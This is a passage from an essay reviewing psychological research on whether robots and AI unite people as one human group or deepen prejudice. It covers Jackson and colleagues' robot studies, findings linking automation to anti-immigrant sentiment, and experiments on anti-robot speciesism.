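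Evidence from the pandemic slightly supports his view. Wang and Peng compared 137 Chinese people who answered the questionnaire in early January 2020 with 182 who answered it that June. Average identification with China was about 38 out of 45 in January and 41 in June. Identification with humanity showed no clear change, although the virus threatened everyone. Wang and Peng argue that people compare their group only with others that are similar and close. Berkeley's football fans, for example, compare their team with Stanford's football team, not its baseball team. This may explain the result, since people can hardly compare themselves with a virus but can compare their country's response to it with other countries' responses.

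AIs that talk and work would be much easier to compare with ourselves. We can't predict from McFarland's scale how high scorers would treat such AIs, because it only compares humanity with smaller groups. A high scorer could be someone who would always put humans first, or a cosmopolitan who would welcome any person, human or not.

### Robots as the outsiders

Jackson and colleagues tested whether robots could make people feel more like one group. They ran six studies with 3,312 participants, most of them recruited online. In the table, "outsiders" means immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation.

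| Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | Anxiety about robots and three measures of prejudice | More anxious people were less prejudiced (r = −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 323 | Reading that robots are taking more jobs, or that they are a fad | Slightly less prejudice after the first article (d = 0.19 to 0.22) |
| 599 | Rating outsiders for roles such as doctor or child's spouse, with or without a robot to rate as well | Outsiders scored 7.7 points higher out of 100 with the robot |
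| 729 | Dividing bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robots | Black workers got $4.67 less than white workers without robots, $1.29 less with them |
| 583 | Writing about robot workers, an anxious moment or breakfast | Robot writers identified with one more group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 607 | Reading about robots marrying people and running for office, or a neutral text | Outsiders scored 5.2 points higher after the robot text |

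The pooled effect is d = 0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had been thinking about robots would have about a 57% chance of being less prejudiced than one who had not.

Some of these results have more ordinary explanations. The third study may show only that people rate possible sons-in-law more generously when the list includes a worse option, such as a robot. The text in the sixth asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots spread, which strongly hinted at the expected response. In parts of the first study's analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from her other answers. That can create a negative correlation by itself, because a person who rates one thing above her own average must rate something else below it.

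The bonus experiment is more persuasive. The average bonus was about $100, participants had no obvious cue about what the researchers expected, and Jackson and colleagues had preregistered their prediction. But the money was imaginary, and the smaller shortfall for Asian workers did not reliably change. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

### Robots as lost jobs

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was bad for workers also tended to think worse of immigrants, even after the researchers adjusted for politics and for worries about other threats to jobs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration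 Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the final experiment, in which participants decided whom a company should lay off. They chose a larger percentage of the immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

Other surveys have similar findings. *Misattributed blame* (2021) finds that American workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more likely to favour immigration restrictions. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) finds that people in six rich countries who lose out from automation wrongly blame migrants. Even in Jackson and colleagues' data from 37 countries, those that had automated fastest over 42 years had also become more openly prejudiced, partly because of rising unemployment.

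The two sets of findings may both be right, because people's reactions may depend on how they see robots. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people draw together when they see robots as a distinct group, like humanoids in a factory. When people see only an economic change, like self-checkout tills, they may worry about competing with each other for the remaining work. This explanation fits most of the results, but in Jackson and colleagues' second study, an article about robots taking jobs slightly reduced prejudice.

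Their suggestion that people blame immigrants because they don't know that machines took the jobs also looks doubtful. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs. They still opposed immigration and trade as before.

The difference may also be due to time. An experiment lasts a few minutes, and the participants then go back to the same jobs. A laid-off translator has months to look for someone to blame, and the AI that replaced her is both an outsider that can talk and the reason she can't pay her rent. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger in her case.

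Even if robots did reliably bring people together, this might harm any AIs with interests. White and black workers, for example, might get along better because both looked down on the machines.

### What has happened with AI so far

Most of these studies are about robots that participants had only imagined, but Wang and Peng asked about AI that people had used. Among 806 Chinese adults, those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more with humanity relative to China (r = 0.30). In a second sample of 886, a tendency to see AI as humanlike and close to human ability entirely accounted for the link. The link was much stronger among 87 Westerners (r = 0.71) than among 90 Chinese participants (r = 0.36). Merely being around AI products was not associated with stronger identification, and in one sample it was associated with slightly weaker identification. People who choose to learn how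 AI works may already have been more outward-looking. The first two surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

AI can also make other people seem less human. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes research by Hye-young Kim and colleagues on this effect, in which seeing a machine as humanlike may lead people to see others as more like machines. The researchers also asked whether the effect would weaken if an AI's abilities were so extreme that people clearly saw it as non-human. If it does, far more capable AIs might do more to unite people than today's moderately humanlike ones.

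Unity can also take an unpleasant form. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes an experiment in which observing highly capable robots made participants want a stricter hierarchy at work if they had read about a disordered society without adequate laws. The robots made no significant difference to participants who had read about an orderly society.

Not everyone treats AI as an outsider. *Our Robots, Our Team* discusses experiments with mixed teams, in which people distinguished between robots on their own team and robots on the other, though less sharply than they did between humans. *Beyond Overlap* reports that among people who thought of AI as part of themselves, those who identified with AI more strongly tended to feel less threatened by it. These findings roughly fit McMahan's idea of many overlapping identities, extended to groups that include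 machines. *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered in January 2026, should add evidence by testing how group identity affects employers' choices between human workers and AI.

### Contempt for the outsiders

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, asked people about robots that looked and thought exactly like humans. In one of their six experiments, with 204 participants, people who saw a photograph of a human and read that it was an advanced robot expected to feel less comfortable with it than people who knew it was a human. In other experiments, participants denied that these robots had intangible qualities such as consciousness, empathy or a soul, largely because the robots weren't biological.

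De Freitas and colleagues regard this as favouritism towards our own species. That seems too quick, because philosophers and scientists also disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, and a participant may reasonably doubt it whatever the experimenter says. In their last experiment, participants who read that the robots did hazardous work were less likely to think the robots could understand being harmed, and felt less moral concern for them. This response is harder to excuse, because a robot's job has no bearing on whether it has a mind. The paper mentions a similar finding about kangaroos, which people considered less capable of suffering when researchers called them food animals. In both cases, people seem to think less of outsiders because they are using them, rather than out of loyalty to their own group.

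The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who scored higher on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. Yet people who identify with all humanity tend to be less ethnocentric. So attachment to human beings and disregard for other species may be separate attitudes, although researchers would have to measure both in the same people to find out. If they are separate, McMahan's claim that human solidarity makes people less sensitive to the suffering of animals needs better evidence.

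Caviola's correlation doesn't prove that speciesism is a prejudice like the others, though critics of speciesism might take it that way. If a survey found that parents who were especially devoted to their own children were also slightly more racist than average, we wouldn't tell them to love their children less. We might advise them to check whether they disliked a new school because of its teaching or because of who else went there. Someone who puts humans first could usefully ask herself the same sort of question.
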